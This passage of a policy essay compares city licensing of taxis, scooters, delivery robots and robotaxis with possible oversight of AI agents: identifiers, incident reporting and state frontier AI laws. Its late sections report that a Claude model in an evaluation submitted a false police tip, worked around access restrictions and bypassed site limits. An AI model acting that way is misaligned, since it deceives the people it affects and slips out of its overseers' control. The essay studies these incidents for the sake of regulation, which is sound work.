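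Keeping robotaxis out also has drawbacks. Suppose a full-time driver covers 40,000 miles a year and crashes about as often as the average driver. At the rates in the IIHS study, replacing about 20 such drivers with Waymos would prevent one injury crash a year. Part of that reduction comes from cars being empty, and results in Minneapolis may differ. A council that votes to require a monitor is roughly choosing to keep 20 jobs and accept one more injury crash a year, and people will disagree about whether that is right. Supporters of robotaxis also say they would help people who can't drive, and disabled passengers whom some drivers have refused to carry.

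### Paying drivers or keeping the cars out

Instead of requiring monitors, a city could let robotaxis in and use some of the money to help drivers. Suppose 100 robotaxis each work 16 hours a day and complete two trips an hour, or about 1.17 million trips a year. One monitor per robotaxi, at $16 an hour, would cost $9.3 million a year, or $8 a trip. If the robotaxis replaced human drivers hour for hour, they would displace the equivalent of about 280 full-time workers.

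A fee of $8 a trip would raise the same $9.3 million. The city could pay it to those 280 people, who would get as much as they would have earned as monitors and be free to train or take another job. A fee of $2 would add much less to the fare and still give each of them about $25,000 over three years. The money would go to the drivers who lost work, whereas the reported terms of the Minneapolis ordinance did not reserve the monitors' jobs for them.

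The comparison changes if an extra $8 a trip would keep the company away. There would then be no monitors and no fees, and existing drivers would keep their passengers. The Minneapolis rule would probably have worked this way, which is why drivers might prefer it to a fund. They would keep the work they know and would not have to trust anyone to pay them later. New York's taxi drivers, after all, had to go on hunger strike to get more debt relief.

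A limit on the number of robotaxis that rises each year would fall between the two. It would give drivers time to leave the trade or retire. If the city auctioned one-year permits, the economic rent could go into the drivers' fund instead of to the first company to arrive.

The city should set up any such fund before robotaxis start carrying passengers. Many drivers work only a few hours a week, so it is hard to tell who lost work to robotaxis and who would have quit anyway. The city could base payments on a driver's past earnings from Uber and Lyft, which the companies already record. The larger obstacle is that a city may lack the legal power to charge robotaxi companies a fee. Texas forbids its cities to charge one, and it is unclear whether Minneapolis can.

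## How have cities licensed scooters and delivery robots?

In March 2018 a company called Bird put electric rental scooters on San Francisco's pavements without the city's permission, KQED reported. Riders unlocked a scooter with a phone and left it wherever their trip ended. Two other companies, Lime and Spin, also launched without permission. The three companies' approach looked like Uber's strategy of launching first and dealing with regulators later.

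The strategy worked less well for scooters. Rental scooters carry their company's name and are usually parked on pavements, so city workers can spot and remove them more easily than ride-hailing cars, which look like any other car. San Francisco impounded more than 500 scooters that spring. It also received nearly 2,000 complaints in two months about scooters being ridden on pavements or blocking them. The city then set penalties for operating without a permit and invited companies to apply for one.

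### Twelve applicants, two permits

Reiskin (2018), the city's director of transportation, explained in *Pilot Powered Scooter Share Permit Program* how the city chose scooter companies. The city could issue up to five 12-month permits. Together the companies could run 1,250 scooters for the first six months and up to 2,500 after that, if the transport agency was satisfied with their performance. Twelve companies applied, including Lyft and an Uber subsidiary, but the agency gave permits to only two, Scoot and Skip, for 625 scooters each.

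With five permits, each company would have had 250 scooters, which several applicants said was too few to attract riders. The agency also expected five small fleets to crowd into the city centre. These reasons were sensible, but the agency's decision left two companies with the market to themselves for a year.

The agency considered how well each applicant had obeyed city rules in the past, which counted against companies that had launched without permission. Skip had launched only in cities that allowed it. Scoot had rented out mopeds in San Francisco for almost six years and had a long relationship with city officials, according to Engadget's *Bird, Lime, Uber and Lyft strike out on SF scooter permits* (2018). A company's past conduct is some of the best evidence a city has about how it will behave, but a rival could call Scoot's advantage favouritism towards an incumbent, and it is hard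 to say how much of it was unfair.

The first results were fairly good. Complaints fell from about 950 a month in spring 2018 to about 150 a month during the first part of the pilot, according to SFMTA's *Powered Scooter Share Mid-Pilot Evaluation*. They kept falling, from 183 in November to 54 in January, as both companies fitted locks for fastening scooters to bike racks. Winter rain probably kept some riders at home, but parking citations also began to fall around when the locks arrived.

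The injury figures are less useful. Skip reported 34 collisions by the end of February, 18 of them with an injury, while Scoot reported none. Axios' *S.F. scooter pilot has some encouraging results* (2019) says that riders took nearly 250,000 trips, 10 percent of them on Scoot. At Skip's collision rate, Scoot would have had about four collisions in its roughly 25,000 trips. Scoot's riders probably had crashes that they didn't report to the company, though Scoot may have been lucky.

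Scoot and Skip used only about half of their allowance. On an average morning in February 2019, they had 617 scooters available out of a permitted 1,250, while ten other applicants could not put out any. Chicago's cab firms once left licences unused too, but Scoot and Skip's shortfall was easier to justify. They lost 1,719 scooters in under five months, more than the whole permitted fleet, mostly or entirely to theft and disappearance.

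Both companies broke some of the promises that had won them their permits. Scoot had not produced the helmet boxes it had described. Skip had promised to keep a fifth of its scooters in the city's southeast, but fell short on 12 of the 28 days in February. Only 143 people had joined the two companies' discount plans for poorer riders. The agency still judged that both were complying with their permits, and in April it allowed them to expand if they met certain conditions, according to SFBay's *Hundreds more electric scooters could soon land on SF streets*.

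A limit that rises with performance gives companies a reason to behave well, but only if they believe the agency might refuse an increase. San Francisco left increases to its "sole discretion", so it could weigh things a formula would miss, such as whether a company was making an honest effort. But companies could not know in advance exactly what they had to achieve.

By June 2023 the city allowed 5,500 scooters, more than four times the original number, according to SFMTA's *Powered Scooter Share Permit Program*. Lime and Spin held the only two permits. The city had turned them down in 2018 after they launched without permission, but that penalty was temporary.

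### How a city counts scooters

Inspectors can't easily count a thousand scooters that move all day, so Los Angeles developed the Mobility Data Specification (MDS), a standard format for sending vehicle data from a company's computers to a city's. Each scooter sends its position to the company. When someone reserves it, starts a ride or parks it, the company's system sends the city a record of the event with its time and place. Because every company uses the same format, the city can use one program to process all their data.

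San Francisco used a version of the Mobility Data Specification (MDS) to enforce its limit of 625 scooters per company. At 8 a.m. each day, it used the last event from each scooter to count how many were on the street. Between January and early March 2019, each company exceeded the limit on only two mornings. But the count left out any scooter that had sent nothing for 48 hours, so one with a dead battery could be blocking a doorway without being counted. The city also had to trust that the companies were sending all their data.

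Los Angeles required scooter companies to provide live location data, carry insurance and pay fees to get a permit (Gonzalez, 2023, *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Dep't of Transp*). Justin Sanchez, who rode scooters there, sued, arguing that the location data requirement violated the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

The Mobility Data Specification (MDS) does not give riders' names to the city. But ACLU of Northern California's *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation (Data Surveillance)* points out that a trip from someone's home to a therapist's office can reveal who took it and why. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2021 (LAist, *LA's Scooter Data Collection Does Not Violate Fourth Amendment, Federal Court Says*, 2021). Seven technologists, planners and privacy researchers then told the appeals court that the judge had been wrong to treat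 the data as anonymous (Albert, *Clinic Files Technologists' Brief in Ninth Circuit Scooter Privacy Case*, 2021).

Sanchez lost the appeal in 2022. The judges reasoned that he had knowingly given the company his location whenever he rented a scooter, according to GMSR, a law firm that filed a brief supporting the city. He therefore couldn't object under the Fourth Amendment when the company passed it on.

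The ruling lets a city demand live data, but it doesn't show that the city needs all of it. A city could enforce its permits with much less than every trip's start and end. A fleet limit requires only a count of scooters, and a parking rule requires only the places where they stop. Planners may want to know which neighbourhoods people travel between, but they could usually work from totals.

The court's reasoning also doesn't help much with delivery robots, because people walking past a robot's cameras haven't agreed to anything, whereas scooter riders choose to use the app. In October 2026, two class actions in Chicago accused the city's robot companies, Coco and Serve, of illegally collecting biometric information, which can identify people by their bodies, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*.

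### Nine robots in San Francisco

San Francisco regulated delivery robots before it regulated scooters, and much more strictly. In December 2017 it allowed companies to test the robots on pavements, but only three per company and nine in the whole city. San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices* lists the other terms. A permit lasts 180 days, with up to two extensions of 90 days each. The robots must stay in industrial districts and off the streets with the most serious crashes, and a human operator must remain within 30 feet.

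Nobody could run a delivery business on these terms, since the person walking with the robot could carry the food. That isn't a fault in itself, because the city intended the permits for research. But unlike the scooter permits, the terms don't include a way for a company with good test results to move on to a larger fleet or a real service.

Pennsylvania took nearly the opposite approach. Its state law classes delivery robots as pedestrians and allows them to travel at 12 miles an hour on pavements and to weigh 500 pounds or more when empty. At that speed, a robot has almost six times the kinetic energy it would have at 5 miles an hour, which is about the top speed of Coco's robots. Classing robots as pedestrians also makes it hard for a city to justify keeping them off the pavement or requiring someone to walk beside them.

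### Chicago's experiment

Chicago has about 100 delivery robots, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026). They operate under an "emerging business permit", which the city offers to businesses that don't fit any existing licence and could endanger the public. Chicago used the same type of permit for a four-month scooter pilot in 2019 (Urbanism Next's *City of Chicago Requirements for Scooter Sharing Emerging Business Permit Pilot Program*).

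The permit lasts two years, and the city meant it to be non-renewable. But in May 2025, with Coco's permit about to expire, an alderman proposed extending it for two more years (McDevitt, 2025, *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit*). The city said it needed more time to test the business, which was plausible because Coco had been delivering for only about six months. Coco was the only operator, so the extension would help an incumbent, although the city said others could still apply. Serve arrived that September with 50 robots.

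Counts of how many people the robots have hurt or inconvenienced vary by source. GovTech's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* says Coco and Serve reported a handful of safety incidents in nearly 30,000 miles in 2025. One man said he needed stitches after tripping over a Serve robot while running for a bus. Serve said he walked away with no visible marks, but it processed a claim for him.

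Chicago resident Josh Robertson started a petition to pause the programme, and its website had collected over 350 incident reports by December 2025 (Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025)). People who visit the website probably already dislike the robots, and some of their reports may be about minor annoyances. But the companies have an incentive to report too few incidents. The city also began taking complaints through its 311 service in December, which should eventually produce a better count than the website or the companies can.

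In March 2026 two delivery robots, one run by Serve and the other by Coco, smashed through the glass of bus shelters within three days. Nobody was hurt, and the companies had to pay for the repairs. Serve said that three sensors on its robot had failed at once. Coco's robot also had trouble detecting the glass, but a remote human operator had decided to steer it through the shelter. Coco's crash is a small warning for cities that want a human monitor in every robotaxi, because a person can make the same mistake the monitor is supposed to catch.

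Local politicians have some control over where the robots go. Coco and Serve wanted to cover all of the 1st Ward, but Alderman Daniel La Spata refused after 83.7 percent of survey respondents strongly opposed it, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026). People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey, so the figure probably overstates the opposition.

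The companies have kept growing elsewhere. In December 2026 Serve expanded to three South Side areas with more than 48,000 residents (CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*). The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the council acts. By then many more restaurants and customers may rely on the robots, which would make it harder for the council to let the pilot lapse.

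### Getting past a robot

A delivery robot can harm someone without touching them, by blocking their way. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student in Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when a delivery robot stopped on the kerb ramp she needed. The lights changed while she was still in the road. Someone on foot could have stepped onto the kerb beside the robot. An average injury rate won't show this kind of problem, because the person may escape unhurt and because wheelchair users are a small share of pavement users.

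Chicago's petition asked the city to publish its findings on accessibility before the programme went any further. Robots can also block a pavement by bunching together, as several Coco robots did in late August 2026 when they left their station. The company blamed a deployment error that had made them all change route at once (ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026)). A runner could go around them, but a blind person or wheelchair user might not have been able to.

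In April 2026, Coco announced that it would share its robots' data on pavement obstacles with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people (Gioino, 2026, *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*). This could help users avoid a fallen branch or a construction site, but it doesn't give them more room when a robot is in the way.

Los Angeles has licensed delivery robots since 2021, but its rules show how hard it is to define obstruction. LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines 2021* (2021) counts a robot as "dwelling", rather than parked, until it has been inactive in one place for over an hour. An hour is a sensible threshold for deciding whether a company is storing robots in the street, but it is far too long for a robot to block a wheelchair user's path.

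There are reports of injuries in Los Angeles too. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026) mentions a cyclist with a head injury and a broken collarbone. The evidence is weak because an AI system wrote the summary, and the accompanying explanation describes humanoid robots and states that no harm occurred.

As of late 2026, no city or state appears to have adopted a licence specifically for humanoid or patrol robots in public places. A permit like Chicago's could probably cover a company renting them out, because Chicago created it for types of business that nobody had planned for.

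### Which permits favoured incumbents?

| Permit | Limit | Could the limit rise? | Length | Who had an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco robots, 2017 | 3 per company, 9 in the city | No | 180 days, plus up to 180 more | The first companies to apply |
| San Francisco scooters, 2018 | 625 per company | Yes, to 2,500 in total after six months | 12 months | Companies with a record of asking permission |
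| Chicago robots, 2022 | Areas of operation | Yes, with local approval | Two years, then extended | Coco, as the first operator |

These permits expire, so none of them could become as valuable as a New York taxi medallion. The $750,000 medallion in the earlier example brought in $30,000 a year. With one year left and no right to renew, it would be worth at most about $29,000, even if the owner could sell it.

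A company that is refused a permit can still enter the market by buying a permit holder. San Francisco turned Bird down, but in 2019 Bird bought Scoot, which had a permit. Cities that choose companies for their good conduct should therefore review a permit when its holder is sold.

Short permits also have drawbacks. A company that may have to leave in a year has little reason to build charging stations or design a better lock, and the city has to keep running competitions. Fees can partly replace a fleet limit and don't require a competition. If a city charges $100 a year for each scooter, a company will remove any that earn less. But a fee won't stop a company from crowding a few profitable streets, so the city would still need parking rules.

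Incumbents can gain more from an extension than from a sale, because an extension lets them keep the business without facing new competitors. Chicago is considering extending its contract with Lyft, which runs Divvy, the city's bike and scooter scheme. In October 2026 a council committee postponed a vote on the extension, and *Lime squeezes out a victory* (Greenfield, 2026) described the delay as a win for Lime. The committee was due to consider the extension again on 3 December (CBS News, *Lyft/Divvy scooter and bike contract extension, gun detection tech are top-of-mind*).

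## Which licence terms suit AI agents, and where does the comparison fail?

Taxi licensing suits a trade with many drivers, who make different mistakes on different days. A company's robotaxis all run the same software, so one fault can stop many of them at once, as happened in San Francisco during a power cut in 2025.

Taxi licensing also relies on cars and drivers staying much the same in the months after they pass a test, but a robotaxi company can replace the software in its whole fleet overnight. Robotaxis are run by a few national companies with large legal departments rather than many small owners. The developer also holds most of the evidence about whether its system is safe.

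### Numbers on the car, cover for the fleet

The rule that vehicles must display a visible identity carries over easily to robotaxis. Chicago wanted number plates in 1903 because police couldn't catch a speeding car, and a robotaxi has no driver to question even when it is stopped. Each car needs a number that people can read from the pavement. Blind pedestrians can't read it, so the company should also have to identify the car from the time and place given in a complaint.

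The number should link to a record of the software the car was running. Otherwise a city might know that two cars passed stopped school buses, but not that both had received the same update the night before. All this costs so little that a handful of untraceable complaints would justify it. To avoid the privacy problem that scooter data raised, the city should see only the part of the log that covers the incident it is investigating.

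Insurance is harder to carry over to AI agents, because insurers rely on crashes being mostly unrelated. Suppose each of 1,000 independent cabs has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 million claim in a year. The insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million, and would see more than 20 in fewer than one year out of 500. Now suppose a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis has a 1 percent chance each year of a fault that makes every car cause such a claim. The average is still $10 million a year, but in any given year the insurer owes either nothing or $1 billion.

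Real faults fall between these extremes, since most do harm only when a car meets a particular situation. Still, a minimum sum for each incident isn't enough. The city should require cover for the worst plausible day, based on how many cars have failed together in the past. If it sets that sum too high, only the largest companies will find an insurer, as happened to jitney drivers with their bonds. Scaling the sum to fleet size would let a newcomer with 20 cars buy a smaller policy. A modest cash bond could pay for towing stalled cars, so the city wouldn't have to sue to recover the money.

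### Two million miles

A company should have to provide evidence of safety before it launches, but miles driven can supply only part of it. In the IIHS study, human drivers had 1.49 injury crashes per million miles. If a robotaxi fleet were exactly as dangerous, its chance of driving m million miles without an injury crash would be

e^(−1.49m)

A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance of covering about 2 million miles without an injury crash, so a clean record over that distance is fairly good evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers. California's 50,000 miles for each testing stage is far too short for this purpose, because the same fleet would have a 93 percent chance of covering it without an injury crash. Human drivers have a fatal crash about once in 50 million miles, so the equivalent distance for fatal crashes is about 150 million miles.

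Requiring a clean record would also be too harsh, because the regulator would often reject good systems. At the injury rate IIHS found for Waymo, a company would have a 43 percent chance of at least one injury crash in 2 million miles.

Before launch, a regulator therefore has to rely mostly on a safety case, closed-road tests of specific hazards, and the company's record in other cities. Most of this evidence comes from the company, which can leave out whatever doesn't help it. Outside reviewers can check the evidence, but they may not be able to publish what they find. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, examines how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had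 found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That concern is reasonable, but readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. A licensing agency could require companies to show it the unredacted evidence, and could itself keep their trade secrets confidential.

Staged expansion produces the missing evidence slowly, because a fleet small enough to limit harm also drives few miles. If each car drives 100 miles a day, 50 cars need 400 days to cover 2 million miles, while 500 cars need only 40. A permit could start with 50 cars for a few months, long enough to learn whether they often block fire engines or stop on kerb ramps. It could then allow 500 while the company builds an injury record.

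The agency should publish the criteria for each stage in advance, which San Francisco largely failed to do for scooters. It should also specify where and when the miles count, or a company could collect them on easy roads in good weather.

### The night of the update

Because a software update can introduce new faults, a licence could require a company to try each major update on a small part of its fleet first. If 50 of its 1,000 cars run the new software for a week, they cover 35,000 miles. A fault that appears once in 10,000 miles would have about a 97 percent chance of showing up, and at worst the fault would stop 50 cars instead of 1,000. The trial wouldn't detect a doubling of the injury rate, because injuries are too rare to measure with 50 cars in a week.

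This rule could also delay a fix for a known danger. The company should be able to send urgent repairs to every car at once if it tells the regulator the same day and explains why it couldn't wait. The regulator would need to check how often companies use this exception. Waymo's recalls over school buses and freeway work zones justify keeping a record of updates. The case for requiring a small trial of every major update depends on how often updates cause new faults, and companies have published little about that.

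### Reports, renewals and suspensions

A company should have to report injuries, blocked emergency vehicles and long stoppages, even when there is no crash. A short notice within 24 hours would let officials act while a fault is still affecting other cars, and the full video and logs could follow a few days later. San Francisco's traffic jams and the Cruise case already justify this.

Reporting can backfire if officials treat the number of reports as a measure of danger. A company that looks hard for problems will report more of them than one that doesn't. The city should therefore penalise companies for failing to report, and check their reports against police records and residents' complaints.

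Expiry and renewal make a company show that it has fixed its faults, as London's short licences did with Uber. They are poorly suited to checking software, which may change dozens of times in a year, so officials should instead examine how the company handled updates, incidents and complaints during the licence term. A term of one to three years seems about right for a new service, and a long, clean record would justify a longer one. But if passengers come to depend on a service and officials renew its licence out of habit, the company will expect renewal and have little reason to fix its faults.

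The power to suspend matters more for a robotaxi fleet than for taxis, because a fault in one car may be present in all of them. It is also harder to use, because suspending a company that runs half the cars in a city could leave thousands of people without a ride, whereas suspending one taxi driver barely affects passengers. Officials may therefore hesitate, so a regulator needs smaller steps, such as stopping a particular software version, or barring the cars from certain streets or from driving in heavy rain. One serious unexplained crash would justify a short suspension, but a longer one should depend on evidence that the fault remains or that the company hid something.

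During testing, a limit on the number of robotaxis restricts how many a shared fault can affect. The city can raise the limit as evidence comes in, as San Francisco did with scooters. After testing, the only good reason for a limit is traffic.

### One thousand permits

Suppose a city caps robotaxis at 1,000 to reduce traffic, and each permit yields $20,000 a year in economic rent. If permits are permanent and transferable, and investors want a 5 percent return, each permit is worth $20,000/0.05, or $400,000, and all 1,000 are worth $400 million.

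If the city gives these permits away, the first companies to arrive get the $400 million. If it auctions them, the city gets the money, but it still faces the transitional gains trap. The owners will have paid $400 million for permits that lose their value if a later council lifts the cap, so they would fight that council as hard as if they had got the permits free.

Now suppose the city auctions one-year permits. Bidders who pay in advance would offer about $19,000 each, or $19 million a year in total. Over the long run this is worth the same $400 million to the city. But permit holders together never have more than $19 million to lose, and almost nothing to lose by the end of the year. The council can end the cap by not holding another auction.

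The auction needs competing bidders, and there may be only two or three. A company bidding alone has no reason to offer more than the minimum. With a minimum of $2,000 per permit, the city would collect $2 million and the company would keep about $18 million in rent. The company could also raise fares, since nobody else would have a permit. The city should set the minimum close to its own estimate of the rent and limit how many permits one company can hold. If some permits go unsold, the city can lower the minimum at the next auction.

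Three-year permits, with a third of them expiring each year, would give companies more reason to invest than one-year permits. Just after each auction, the remaining rent on all the permits would be worth about $37 million, still less than a tenth of the value of permanent permits.

A congestion fee would remove the need for a cap. At $1 a mile on busy streets at busy times, a company would pay $20,000 a year for a car that drives 20,000 such miles, about as much as for a permit, and nothing for a car that works in the suburbs in the evening. Under a cap, the permit costs the same wherever the car goes, so the company will send it to the most profitable streets, which are often the most crowded.

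| Design | City receives | Holders could lose if the policy ended | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent permits, given away | Nothing | $400 million | First companies keep the rent |
| Permanent permits, auctioned | $400 million, once | $400 million | Cap is hard to lift |
| One-year permits, auctioned | About $19 million a year | Up to $19 million | Few bidders, little investment |
| Three-year permits, a third auctioned each year | About $18 million a year | Up to $37 million | Few bidders |
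| Congestion fee, no cap | Depends on driving | No permit value | City may set the wrong price |

The fee has problems too. If $1 a mile is too low, the streets fill up, and companies will lobby against an increase. The city needs to know how many miles each fleet drives on busy streets each hour, but it doesn't need records of individual trips. It should also charge human drivers, whose cars take up the same space.

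Both the fee and the auctions give the city a reason to care about revenue. A council that relies on $19 million a year from scarce permits may keep them scarce, and one that relies on a fee may set it too high. But the fee leaves nobody with a permit to defend, so it looks like the best choice where a city has the power to charge one. One-year or three-year auctions are a reasonable second choice.

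### A false tip in Philadelphia

Software agents have no vehicle for an inspector to stop. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

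Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the tip included the sentence "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and that its name and contact fields were blank. The tip went to spam and never reached detectives, so it did little damage. A more convincing one could have wasted an investigator's time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

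Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October. The model had sent the tip 81 days earlier, and nobody at the company or the police department knew about it for the first 72 days, whereas people notice a robotaxi that blocks a street for even an hour.

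City licensing would have been a poor way to prevent this. The model was working through random websites, so Anthropic would have needed a licence from every city whose site might come up. Local number plates once caused motorists a similar but milder problem, because a car can reach only a few towns in a day.

### A number plate for software

An agent identifier is the closest thing software has to a number plate. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposed giving one to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, much as each Boeing 747 has its own identity. Anyone dealing with the agent could then look up information about it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) explains that an identifier could link an action to the agent's user, its developer and the company that deployed it. A simpler version would show only that some AI agent was involved.

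*AICID* (2026) presents an existing prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each record lists the base model, its version and the human operator, and a journal could ask for the system's identifier when it receives a manuscript. A police website could ask for the identifier when it receives a tip. If the Philadelphia form had received one, it could have rejected the submission or flagged it as coming from an AI, and the department would have known whom to call in July.

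This would have worked only if Claude had attached the identifier and the website had checked it. A tip line also has to accept anonymous messages, because witnesses may be afraid to give their names. An agent without an identifier can leave the name blank too, which makes it harder to spot than a car without a plate because its message looks like one from an anonymous witness.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that in some cases Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. An agent that does this might also get around a request for an identifier, unless the website's software rejects any submission without one.

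*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists further weaknesses of identifiers. Criminals could steal them, or use them to target particular agents and their users. Identifiers would still help officials respond to incidents and stop an agent that is causing harm. But stopping one agent does little if the fault is in the model, because thousands of other copies have it too. So the identifier has to show which version of the model is running, as with robotaxi software.

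An identifier also has to work outside the place that issued it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one system, from global ones that anyone on the internet can look up. A Philadelphia identifier that nobody in Chicago could read would be of little use, so cities are the wrong bodies to design identifiers for AI agents.

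Some other licence terms suit software agents better. A developer can expand an agent's access in stages, testing it on copies of websites before letting it use real ones. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic did something similar after the Philadelphia case, when it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Insurance could cover some losses, though a shared fault could produce claims in many countries at once. A fleet limit makes little sense, because a company can start and stop copies of an agent in seconds. Website owners can instead limit how many requests their sites accept.

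Whether a regulator can suspend an AI agent depends on who controls the software. Anthropic can switch off Claude or restrict its access to the web. But some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and no regulator can recall all the copies.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The comparison below draws on *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, and *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

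| Duty of a large developer | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 2028 |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report an imminent risk to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
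| File a disclosure statement in order to operate | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of these laws would clearly have required Anthropic to report the false tip. One reason is that the model was probably too small. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Haiku 4.5 is older and smaller than those models. For models below the threshold, California and Illinois only encourage developers to report incidents.

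The tip also doesn't fit the definition of a critical safety incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in the version the state Senate passed, covers events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring. It doesn't list a false statement to the police that hurts nobody. New York's definition is very similar.

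Even if the laws had applied, they would have done little about the 72 days before anyone looked, because their deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic told the police nine days after it found the tip, which would have met California's deadline but missed the other two. A better rule would also require developers whose agents act on live websites to check the agents' logs within a few days.

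Reports under these laws go to state agencies, not to the people affected. California exempts its reports from its public records law, as the text on Counsel Stack shows. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but Philadelphia's police might not have known about a report filed in Sacramento.

The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois look most like a licence, since a large developer may not operate a frontier model there without filing one. But the statement mainly covers who owns the company and whom to contact. The Illinois text gives the state no power to reject a statement because a model is unsafe, or to suspend a developer. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company required to file.

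The Illinois audit is more demanding. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), auditors will assess a developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law. The developer must let them see unredacted documents, but may restrict note-taking and make them read on its premises. It also chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the payment can't depend on the result. The audit's main limit is that the developer writes the safety framework, so an auditor can confirm that the developer followed it without deciding whether it was good enough.

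OpenAI endorsed SB 315, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Stigler would have been suspicious of a large company supporting regulation of its own industry, but the audits SB 315 requires apply only to companies with high revenue, so they do little to keep small rivals out.

There is better evidence that companies got the laws weakened. New York dropped an audit requirement after negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York also cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. California made the same cut and narrowed some categories of incident to include only those that cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An earlier version of California's bill would have required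 audits from 2030, as CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows.

### What each government can do

California bars new city rules aimed at how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois reserves only the regulation of frontier models to the state, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes its law as stopping cities from regulating AI. Chicago can probably still license delivery robots, though a company whose robots ran on a frontier model might argue otherwise. New York's frontier AI law doesn't mention local rules.

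For robotaxis, a city can manage its streets while a state or national government judges the driving system. A city can do less to govern software agents, but it controls its own websites. Philadelphia could require identifiers on forms where anonymity isn't important, such as permit applications, and limit automated submissions on its other forms.

A state can require audits and incident reports from any large AI developer that does business there. It could also extend reporting to smaller models that act on other people's systems, since computing power is a poor predictor of whether an agent will do harm, such as filing a false police report. A state would struggle to judge the most advanced models by itself, and different states could easily reach different conclusions about the same model.

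A national government could examine an AI model once for the whole country and order a recall when an update goes wrong. It could also require access to evidence that developers won't publish, and set one format for agent identifiers. But it would need other countries' help with agents that run abroad. Philadelphia could at least get an explanation from Anthropic, an American company that had kept its logs and came forward. An anonymous operator overseas might not have kept logs or come forward.
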